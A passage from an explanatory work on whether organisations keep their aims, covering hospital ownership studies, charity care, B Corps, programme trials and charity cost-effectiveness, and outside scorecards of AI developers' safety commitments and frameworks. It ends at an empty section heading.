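If for-profit status itself raises death rates, they should rise when a hospital becomes for-profit. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha tested this in 2014 by comparing 237 American hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Finances improved more at the hospitals that converted. But the researchers detected no difference in how death rates or the quality of care changed, or in the share of patients who were poor or from ethnic minorities.

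An earlier study by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002), using data from the 1980s and 1990s, found instead that deaths rose in the first year or two after hospitals became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits climbed. After that, the harm was much smaller. Hospitals may have converted more carefully by the 2000s, or closer outside scrutiny may have made it harder to lower the quality of care.

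Later studies looked at related changes of owner. Mark Duggan and colleagues (2023) studied American public hospitals that passed to private operators, and found that the hospitals became more profitable but treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song (2023) compared 259 hospitals with 51 that private equity firms had bought. Infections, falls and other harms to patients in hospital rose by about 25% at the acquired hospitals relative to the comparison group, but deaths didn't rise. Neither study isolates the effect of losing nonprofit status, because the hospitals in the first were public before the change and those in the second had various types of owner.

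Conversions are better evidence about the effect of legal form than comparisons between existing hospitals, because they show the same hospital before and after the change. The finding by Joynt and colleagues therefore suggests that much of the difference between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals may come from where they are, whom they treat and how they began. But hospitals often look for a buyer when they are short of money. If a converted hospital would otherwise have closed a ward or dismissed nurses, the new owner's money could have prevented some deaths while the owner's incentives caused others, leaving the death rate unchanged.

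### Do nonprofit hospitals give more free care?

Most American nonprofit hospitals pay no federal income tax, and in return they have to benefit their communities. One way is charity care (free or discounted treatment for people who can't pay), but federal law sets no minimum amount for it.

Bai, Zare and colleagues, in *Analysis Suggests Government And Nonprofit Hospitals’ Charity Care Is Not Aligned*, compared hospitals' spending on charity care in 2018. For every $100 of expenses, nonprofit hospitals collectively spent $2.30 on charity care, for-profit hospitals $3.80 and government hospitals $4.10, according to a summary by the health policy news organisation Tradeoffs.

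Another study used the same year's data and found no significant difference in charity care between nonprofits and for-profits, according to the Lown Institute's *Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals provide similar levels of charity care, study finds*. The two findings can both be right, because the studies seem to have weighted hospitals differently. Bai and colleagues appear to have added up all the money in each group, which gave large hospitals far more weight than small ones, while the second study averaged across hospitals, counting each equally. It also found that large for-profits spent more than large nonprofits, but that very small nonprofits spent more than very small for-profits.

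These invented figures show how that could produce both results. Each group has one large hospital with $900 million in expenses and one small hospital with $100 million.

| Charity care per $100 of expenses | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Small hospital | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| Average of the two hospitals | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Both hospitals' money added together | $2.30 | $3.90 |

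The total better shows how much free care taxpayers get in return for nonprofits' tax exemption, while the average better predicts what a typical hospital does. Neither shows that nonprofits clearly provide more free care than for-profits.

Location may matter more than ownership. The Lown Institute found much larger differences between states than between nonprofits and for-profits, partly because some states had expanded Medicaid and so had fewer uninsured patients. A hospital in a state that hadn't expanded Medicaid could provide a lot of charity care simply because more of its patients couldn't pay. The two groups of hospitals also differed little when the institute added subsidised health services and community health programmes, with nonprofits spending 2.88% of their expenses and for-profits 2.57%.

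The answer can also depend on the measure. In McHugh and colleagues' study, uncompensated care, which usually includes unpaid bills as well as charity care, averaged a share of 9% at nonprofit hospitals and 7% at for-profit ones. That study covered ten states in 2024, so it doesn't overturn the national figures for 2018.

The theory of nonprofit trust doesn't predict more charity care, so poor results on charity care don't refute it. The non-distribution constraint stops managers from paying themselves the surplus, but they can still spend it on buildings, research or higher salaries rather than on the poor. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that nonprofit status may reassure doctors in particular, who would otherwise worry that owners would keep the money. A nonprofit hospital could therefore take better care of its paying patients and its doctors than a for-profit one does, and still turn away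 people who can't pay.

### Benefit corporations, B Corps and foundation owners

In the United States, a company that wants to commit legally to a purpose without giving up investors can become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company have. Its charter names a public purpose, and its directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests. But the company can still pay out its profits, so d stays at 1 in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The theory of nonprofit trust therefore gives little reason to expect that this legal form alone will make a company treat its customers better.

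Enforcement is also weak. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not customers, workers or neighbours, can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter requires more. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also approve giving up the status. Some other states require annual public reports, but when the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray checked a sample of benefit corporations in 2015, fewer than one in ten had complied.

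Certified B Corps are a separate group from benefit corporations. They are certified by a nonprofit called B Lab. In some places a company can be certified without being a benefit corporation, and a benefit corporation doesn't have to be certified. For many years a company needed 80 out of 200 points on B Lab's assessment, so a good score on the environment could make up for a poor one on workers. B Lab published new standards in 2025 that set minimum requirements in every area.

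B Corps may well treat people better than the average company, since they have to pass an assessment. But that wouldn't show that certification improved them, because companies that already treat people well can pass most easily. Companies can also let their certification lapse, as the online marketplace Etsy did in 2017 rather than become a benefit corporation, which B Lab required for continued certification.

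Little of the research on B Corps tests whether they do more good than other companies. Much of it concerns why companies seek certification and how it affects their business. For example, Simon Parker and colleagues (2019) found that companies grew more slowly for a while after certification. A difference-in-differences study of injuries, pay or pollution would be a better test. There is even less evidence on benefit corporations, and no research comparable to the studies of care homes shows whether that legal form changes outcomes for the public.

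There is more evidence about companies controlled by charitable foundations, especially Danish ones such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. This arrangement is closer to the non-distribution constraint, because the foundation usually can't sell its controlling stake easily and has no owners of its own to enrich. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that such companies borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer than others. Christa Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that they also have better reputations, pay more and keep their staff for longer.

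Staff may benefit from this, but founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. Such companies can afford to pay well and would probably have survived for a long time anyway. The research also covers effects on customers much less. According to a US Senate investigation published in 2021, Novo Nordisk repeatedly raised the American list prices of its insulin in step with rivals that had no controlling foundation. It announced large price cuts in 2023. Novo Nordisk's foundation gives large sums to medical research, so a fair account of its effects would have to weigh those grants against what the higher prices cost patients and insurers.

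## Whether sincere programmes achieve what they aim at

A non-profit organisation can mean well, do exactly what it promised and still not help anyone. This is means–ends decoupling without hypocrisy, and it is easiest to see when researchers choose at random who receives a programme.

### Two attempts to keep young people out of crime

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard professor of medicine and social ethics, set out to keep boys in two working-class areas near Boston from becoming criminals. His Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave each boy a paid counsellor, who visited about twice a month, tutored him, took him on trips, encouraged him to attend church and summer camp, and advised his family. The boys took part for an average of 5.5 years.

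Cabot also wanted a fair test. Psychologists sorted 650 boys into pairs using 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Wartime shortages later cut the study to 253 pairs. Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no measurable effect on crime, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*.

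In the mid-1970s the criminologist Joan McCord found records for 480 of the men. About two-thirds of the treated men thought the programme had helped them, but McCord (1978) reported that the treated men as a group had done worse than the men who got no help. They were more likely to have died before 35 and to have shown signs of alcoholism, mental illness or stress-related disease.

The differences in crime between treated men and controls were small. Ring (1995) reports in *Is Counselling Useful?* that 72 treated men had juvenile records, compared with 67 controls, and that 49 treated men had committed serious crimes as adults, compared with 42 controls. Fewer treated men than controls had committed minor crimes as adults (119 compared with 126).

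The coin toss may also have left the treated boys slightly worse off from the start. A reanalysis cited in *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2023) found small differences favouring the controls on 19 of 20 background measures. For example, 31% of treated boys had an absent father, compared with 23% of controls.

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, checked death records 72 years after the programme ended. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both men, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died, a risk ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). They concluded that the excess deaths seen in middle age had not persisted. But the ratio has to be close to 1 when nearly everyone in both groups has died. In a comparison that also used the dates of death, the estimated death rate was 18% higher among treated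 men, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher, which is consistent with either no effect or a serious one.

The study is therefore good evidence that years of devoted help failed to prevent crime, and weaker evidence that the help did lasting harm. The harm, if real, may have come from boys encouraging each other to misbehave at summer camp. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, reports support for this explanation. But camp attendance was not randomised, so the boys who went may already have been more inclined to get into trouble.

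The evidence of harm is stronger for Scared Straight and similar programmes, which take teenagers into prisons so that inmates can frighten them out of crime. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American experiments with 946 participants. According to MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, the odds of offending across the seven experiments that could be combined were 68% higher for those who went (odds ratio 1.68, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36).

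If 30 of every 100 similar teenagers would have offended anyway, an odds ratio of 1.68 means that about 42 of every 100 who visited a prison would offend, with a confidence interval of about 34 to 50. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) found in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a later edition of the review, that the harm remained statistically significant after they removed a study with poor randomisation, a study that had lost many participants, or both. They concluded that such programmes are worse than doing nothing.

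### Microcredit

Microcredit lenders make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many supporters hoped that borrowers would start businesses and escape poverty. In 2006, Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank, which he founded in Bangladesh, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

In 2015 the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman summarised six randomised trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. They described the effects as modestly positive but not transformative. Some households expanded their businesses or gained more freedom over how to earn and spend, but there was little evidence that access to loans raised average incomes. There was also little evidence that the loans trapped borrowers in debt, as some critics had feared.

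Averages can hide a benefit to borrowers, because most people who can get a loan don't take one. In the Indian trial, researchers chose at random which neighbourhoods of Hyderabad would get a lender's branch. More than a year later, households in those neighbourhoods were only about 9 percentage points more likely to have a microcredit loan than households in the other neighbourhoods. If each extra loan had raised the borrower's income by 20%, the neighbourhood's average income would have risen by less than 2%, which a survey could easily miss.

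Averages can also hide a few large successes. Rachael Meager (2022) combined data from seven microcredit trials and found almost no effect on household outcomes between the 5th and 75th percentiles. Near the top, she found large but uncertain gains, particularly among households with business experience. A lender that sought out experienced shopkeepers might therefore achieve more than the average effect, but it would help fewer of the poorest people.

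### How often tested programmes work

Famous failures can mislead as much as famous successes, so a base rate of success has to come from a collection that includes every result. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials, covering more than 1.2 million pupils, from two funders that publish all their trials, the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance in the United States.

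On average, the programmes raised attainment by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd percentile. Earlier education research had typically reported effects of 0.25 to 0.50. Only 23% of the trials found a statistically significant benefit. Another 3% found significant harm, which is about the share that chance would produce if none of the programmes had any effect.

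The other 74% did not necessarily fail. Suppose a trial estimates an effect of zero, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.25 standard deviations. Children aged about 10 or 11 improve by roughly 0.23 standard deviations in a year on standardised reading tests. The programme might therefore have put pupils about a year ahead, set them back about a year or had no effect.

To separate evidence of failure from a lack of evidence, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how likely the results would be if the programme worked with how likely they would be if it had no effect. They treated values between one-third and 3 as uninformative.

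| Result of the trial | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Favours the view that the programme works | 23% |
| Favours the view that it has no effect | 38% |
| Uninformative | 40% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

In the typical trial, a programme with the average benefit, an effect of 0.06, had only a 17% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The trials also compared programmes with what schools would otherwise have done, so a result of zero may mean that a programme was as good as the usual teaching.

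It isn't clear why the effects were so small. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest that the research behind the programmes may have been unreliable, that schools may have carried out good ideas badly, or that the exams may have been too broad to detect real improvements. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues found that EEF trials published up to 2025 were no more precise than earlier ones. They argue that cheaper methods without random assignment may often guide schools better, because they can include many more pupils at a moderate risk of bias.

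Government "nudges", such as reworded letters and reminders, also look more effective in published trials than in complete records. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples.

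Someone who knows only that a sincere organisation runs a plausible programme should therefore expect a small benefit, and shouldn't be surprised if there is none. Even that may be too optimistic, because the funders had picked the education programmes for looking promising.

### How much charities differ in good done per dollar

A small average benefit can come from many mediocre programmes and a few excellent ones. The philosopher Toby Ord (2013) looked at estimates for 108 health programmes in the reference work *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. For each $1,000 spent, the worst programme provided 0.02 years of healthy life, the median about 5 and the best 300. On these figures, the same money would do 60 times as much good in the best programme as in the median one.

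Most people don't expect such differences. When Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked about charities that help the world's poor, members of the public typically guessed that the best were 1.5 times as effective as the average, while experts typically guessed 100 times.

Analysts usually build these estimates by multiplying several uncertain numbers. In an invented example, a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets at $5 each, which buys 200,000 nets. If half go to young children who would otherwise have slept without one, the charity has protected 100,000 children. If each net lowers a child's risk of dying by 0.2 percentage points, the charity has prevented 200 deaths at $5,000 each. But if a net really costs $10, only a quarter reach unprotected children and the risk falls by 0.1 points, each death prevented costs $40,000, which is eight times the original estimate even though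 each of the three numbers was wrong only by a factor of two.

An error in a cost estimate can make a programme look far more cost-effective than it is. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell checked a reference work's estimate for treating children with intestinal worms, which looked like one of the best bargains in global health. The published cost was $3.41 per year of healthy life. After GiveWell corrected mistakes in the calculation, the cost was $326.43.

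Errors like this are most common at the top of a ranking, because a programme can get there by being excellent or by having its benefits overestimated. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves, the correction is:

best guess = average + r × (estimate − average)

r = (spread of true effects)² ÷ [(spread of true effects)² + (spread of errors)²]

Suppose charities achieve 10 units of good per $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10. Then r, the share of the variance in estimates that comes from real differences between charities, is 5² ÷ (5² + 10²), or 0.2. A charity with an estimate of 40 probably achieves about 16 (10 + 0.2 × 30). If it has the highest estimate, it is still the best choice, but it is probably about 1.6 times as good as the average rather than four times. The correction is smaller if a few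 charities are far better than the rest, as many experts believe.

After allowing for such errors, Benjamin Todd (2023) guessed from data he collected on several areas of social policy that the best measurable programmes in an area are usually about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. If so, the choice of programme would still matter a great deal.

Rankings of education programmes are noisy too. Sims and colleagues found that an experiment with a middling result typically couldn't be distinguished from experiments whose results ranged from the 10th to the 70th percentile. A donor can use such a ranking to avoid the worst programmes, but has little reason to prefer the third-ranked programme to the eighth.

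### What tests leave out

Some valuable work is hard to test. A charity that campaigns to ban lead in paint can't randomly assign bans to countries, and it may fail for ten years before a single law protects millions of children. Donors who fund only what trials can measure will neglect such work. But a charity that achieves nothing can also say its work is hard to test, so campaigners should still state what they expect to happen and by when, such as a draft law within three years, and who could confirm that their work contributed to it.

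Untested programmes may be worse than tested ones because nobody has weeded out the failures, and because people who suspect that their programme doesn't work have a reason to avoid a trial. But they may also be better, because the benefit is too obvious to need a new test. For example, a charity that delivers a proven vaccine only has to show that it reaches children who would otherwise have missed it.

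Small organisations often can't afford a trial. The Education Endowment Foundation spends around £500,000 on each of its trials, so the lack of one is weak evidence against a charity with a budget of £200,000. Such a charity could still rely on trials of the same programme elsewhere, and let outsiders check that it delivers the programme in the same way.

### Stopping what fails

Good intentions and faithful delivery don't guarantee results, so we should ask whether an organisation commissions independent evaluations of its programmes, publishes bad results and stops programmes that fail. An organisation that cared mainly about its reputation or income would have reason to avoid these practices, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a mission statement. They also make it more likely that an organisation's money goes to programmes that work.

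Evidence Action, an American nonprofit, ran a programme called No Lean Season, which offered poor farm labourers in Bangladesh a loan of about $20 to travel for work in the months before harvest, when jobs are scarce and many families go hungry. In an experiment between 2008 and 2011, households offered money were much more likely to send someone away to work, and they ate more. A second experiment in 2014 also had positive results.

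In 2017 Evidence Action tested No Lean Season on a large scale, with loans to over 40,000 labourers, and found little effect. GiveWell had named the programme a top charity at the end of that year, before the results were available. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that the two organisations then agreed that it should lose that status. No Lean Season stopped raising money while it tried to work out what had gone wrong, according to NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019).

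Later research by Mushfiq Mobarak, an economist on the original experiment, and colleagues suggests that loan officers had favoured people who would have travelled anyway. If so, the charity could have made every loan it promised and still changed very little.

Evidence was only part of the reason the programme closed in 2019. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* also cites a problem with the charity's local partner, which led it to end the partnership. GiveWell reports that this was the deciding factor, before the results of another trial were in. Evidence Action also had other programmes to run, and GiveWell already knew about the disappointing trial, so admitting failure did less harm to the charity than it would have done to one with a single programme and no informed donors.

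Evidence Action has dropped other programmes for different reasons, without proof that they had failed. A trial of nutrition advice for Kenyan mothers was inconclusive because of contamination, which usually means that the comparison group was exposed to the programme too. Money ran short for Winning Start, which sent young volunteers to tutor Kenyan schoolchildren, so Evidence Action paused it and later wound it down. The volunteers had reported that 65% of pupils moved up at least one reading level, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

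An organisation should not close a programme after every disappointing trial. If the trial was too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, the organisation would often do better to run a larger one or look at similar programmes elsewhere. The case for stopping is strong when the results are precise enough to rule out a benefit that would justify the cost.

In 2024 the founders of the Maternal Health Initiative, a young charity that promoted family planning after childbirth in Ghana, closed the organisation because their pilot and a review of other research had convinced them that the work was less cost-effective than they had hoped. Their decision is stronger evidence of sincerity than Evidence Action's, because they gave up their own jobs and had no other programme to fall back on.

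## Scoring AI developers against their published commitments

Nobody can run a randomised trial of AI companies, so outsiders often start with the narrower question of whether a developer has kept its published promises. Several groups score developers on checks like this. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got 83% from one group, 33% from another and a C from a third, because the groups measured different things.

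### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers, with help from outside experts
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
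3. protect unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. mark AI-generated images and audio
6. publish what their models can and can't do, and the results of safety tests
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and journalism didn't count.

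The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

### From a promise to a score

The third commitment concerns a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to keep the weights in a secure environment, to give access only to staff who need it, and to set up "a robust insider threat detection program". Wang and colleagues made each of these promises an indicator.

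On insider threats, Anthropic got a point because its safety policy mentions an insider risk programme. OpenAI got zero because the researchers found no evidence of one. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also got zero because, although they offer related security services to customers, they hadn't clearly said that they protect their own models this way.

Anthropic lost the point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically include restrictions on access to the weights. OpenAI got that point for describing an internal system that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Both companies scored two points out of three.

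The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 23% in the detailed results. The difference comes from how Palantir was scored. Palantir is a data analysis company that, as far as the researchers know, doesn't develop frontier models. The detailed tables give it all three points by default, while the summary counts it among the companies with none.

### What a zero shows

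A company can get a zero because it has no insider threat programme, has one but hasn't disclosed it, or described it somewhere the researchers didn't find. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others doesn't show that a company broke that commitment.

How much we can learn from a company's silence about an insider threat programme depends on how often companies with one would mention it. Suppose 30% of companies with a programme describe it publicly, and 5% of companies without one claim to have it. A public description then has a likelihood ratio of 6 (0.30 ÷ 0.05), which is strong evidence that the programme exists. The ratio for silence is about 0.74 (0.70 ÷ 0.95), so someone who initially put the chance of a programme at 50% should lower it only to about 42%.

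When a company would have every reason to disclose that it kept a commitment, its silence is better evidence that it did not. A scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws works only if those people know about it, so a company that has one will nearly always advertise it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the fourth commitment, which covers such schemes, and most of those eight had probably not kept it.

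Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of a company's security could help thieves. But at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators, so they think the others could say more without extra risk. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest that companies could report on each one six months after signing.

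### How much depends on the scorers

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If they had awarded points at random, at the same overall rate, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed and settled the scores they disagreed on. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise of "protecting children".

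Where commitments were vaguely worded, the researchers had to choose how strict to be. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were much stricter about helping citizens understand AI, and gave no company that point. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the fund's description covered what AI can do and not AI's nature, limitations and impact.

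Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Companies whose main models don't generate images or audio automatically got all four points for marking such content. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored 13 out of 30 (43%), including those four. Excluding those four indicators, it would have scored 9 out of 26 (35%).

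The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies could earn two of the 30 points through membership, because the forum shares information about risks, but that explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September, but six of the seven July signatories were forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

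The commitments may also not have covered every model that the researchers examined. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft signed that version, yet the researchers scored its reporting on Phi-4, a fairly small model. Microsoft had published safety tests for Phi-4, but it lost the point because none of them covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. If the commitments didn't apply to Phi-4, Microsoft didn't break them by omitting those tests.

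Companies have sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta says that it kept the commitment on sharing information by publishing details of its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. The commitment doesn't include that condition, so Meta's reading is defensible. Salesforce cites its reward scheme for reporting flaws, but hasn't said that the scheme covers its AI systems. Anthropic published a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. The researchers recommend the page as a model for other companies, though a company that lists its own actions can still exaggerate them.

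Even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't show that the commitments changed anything, because the researchers searched for actions from the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed, and didn't score companies that never signed.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company would do if they appeared. Several other companies made the same promise later.

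Outsiders can check this promise by looking for the document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework. Six others had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul, ten had published a framework and four were among the six that had not. The researchers placed the other two, IBM and Samsung, in neither group.

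Mistral, a French developer, had promised a framework but had none. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they had never promised one. A score based only on promise-keeping would penalise Mistral and not DeepSeek, although both had left the public equally uninformed. A company can avoid such a penalty by promising nothing, so it is worth scoring what developers do as well as whether they kept their word.

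### What the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

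One criterion is how often a company will retest its models. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic got 100% for setting both a time interval and a limit on how much more computing power it can use before testing again. Seven of the twelve companies got 10% or less. On security, xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". It got zero because a reader couldn't tell from this what it had done.

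Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The percentages measure how closely the text of each framework matched a demanding standard, not how many of its promises a company kept. The researchers call the standard aspirational because AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices.

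A company that copied the best existing version of every item would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot without inventing anything new. The gap is largest for responsibility and oversight, where the best existing practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. For example, most frameworks don't mention a senior executive in charge of risk.

Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which leaves the company free to decide later. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Applying the seven questions to these frameworks would reveal the same gaps, above all the lack of a threshold.

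Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, already exceeded the draft's limits in tests of its hacking ability. The draft was not yet a commitment, but the timing suggests that xAI was backing away from the limits more than revising them because of something it had learned.

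Like other disclosure scores, these don't show what companies do. xAI promised to share its safety test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. But some companies may be more careful than their frameworks suggest.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

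### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers much more than promises, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety" (preparing for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded companies in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

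The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute also sent every company a survey of 35 questions.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
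| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Z.ai and Mistral had not published a safety framework two years after promising one in Seoul. Existential safety was the weakest area, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents. Suppose four experts graded each of the six areas. If two of them had graded OpenAI one step (0.3 points) higher in a single area, its overall score would have risen by 0.025 (2 × 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), enough for a C+. The institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use after the previous edition, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company got worse.

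### Do the publisher's views affect the grades?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed an October 2025 statement, which it organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. It also scores them on whether they answered its survey.

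A company may refuse to sign the statement because it thinks a ban would do more harm than good, and it breaks no promise by refusing. The index therefore partly measures whether a company agrees with the institute. But if no developer has signed, the indicator lowers every developer's grade without affecting the ranking.

These two indicators belong to the information-sharing area, which has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If the experts weighted all ten equally, each would count for one-sixtieth of the total. Going from an F to an A+ on one of them would then add about 0.07 (4.3 ÷ 60) to the overall score, and doing so on both would add about 0.14. That is less than the gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI (0.38) and between OpenAI and Google DeepMind (0.27). But an extra 0.07 would have lifted xAI, which had answered the survey in earlier editions, from an F to a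 D−.

The survey may matter more than this, because the experts also used the answers as evidence in other areas, such as how well a company protects whistleblowers. The five companies that answered are the five with the highest scores. More careful companies may also be more open, or answering the survey may raise a company's grades, but we can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

Another test is to remove existential safety and information sharing, the areas where the institute's views seem most likely to affect the grades. When the remaining published grades are averaged, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay at the top in the same order, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral stay at the bottom. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. The institute's choice of areas therefore has little effect on the ranking, although different standards could have changed how many companies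 failed.

The choice of experts is harder to test. The Future of Life Institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and left the grading to them. But several are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Equally qualified experts who think extinction unlikely might have given higher grades on the same evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven experts disagreed.

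The institute has sensible reasons for its other choices. It uses a survey because companies publish little about matters such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. It let the experts decide how much each indicator should count so that they could emphasise what they thought most important, though this makes it harder for anyone else to reproduce the grades. It included existential safety because leading researchers consider planning for it urgent and the main governance frameworks don't explicitly address it.

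The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies say or easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It left out how well companies protect their model weights because they publish so little about it, so a company that protects its weights poorly could still get a good grade. For current harms, the index relies largely on standard model tests, which the institute says probably understate the harm to people.

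Google DeepMind made a similar complaint when the institute and SaferAI published earlier ratings in July 2025, saying that the ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account. This may well be true, but it is hard to judge while the rest of that work is not public.

### What agreement between the rankings shows

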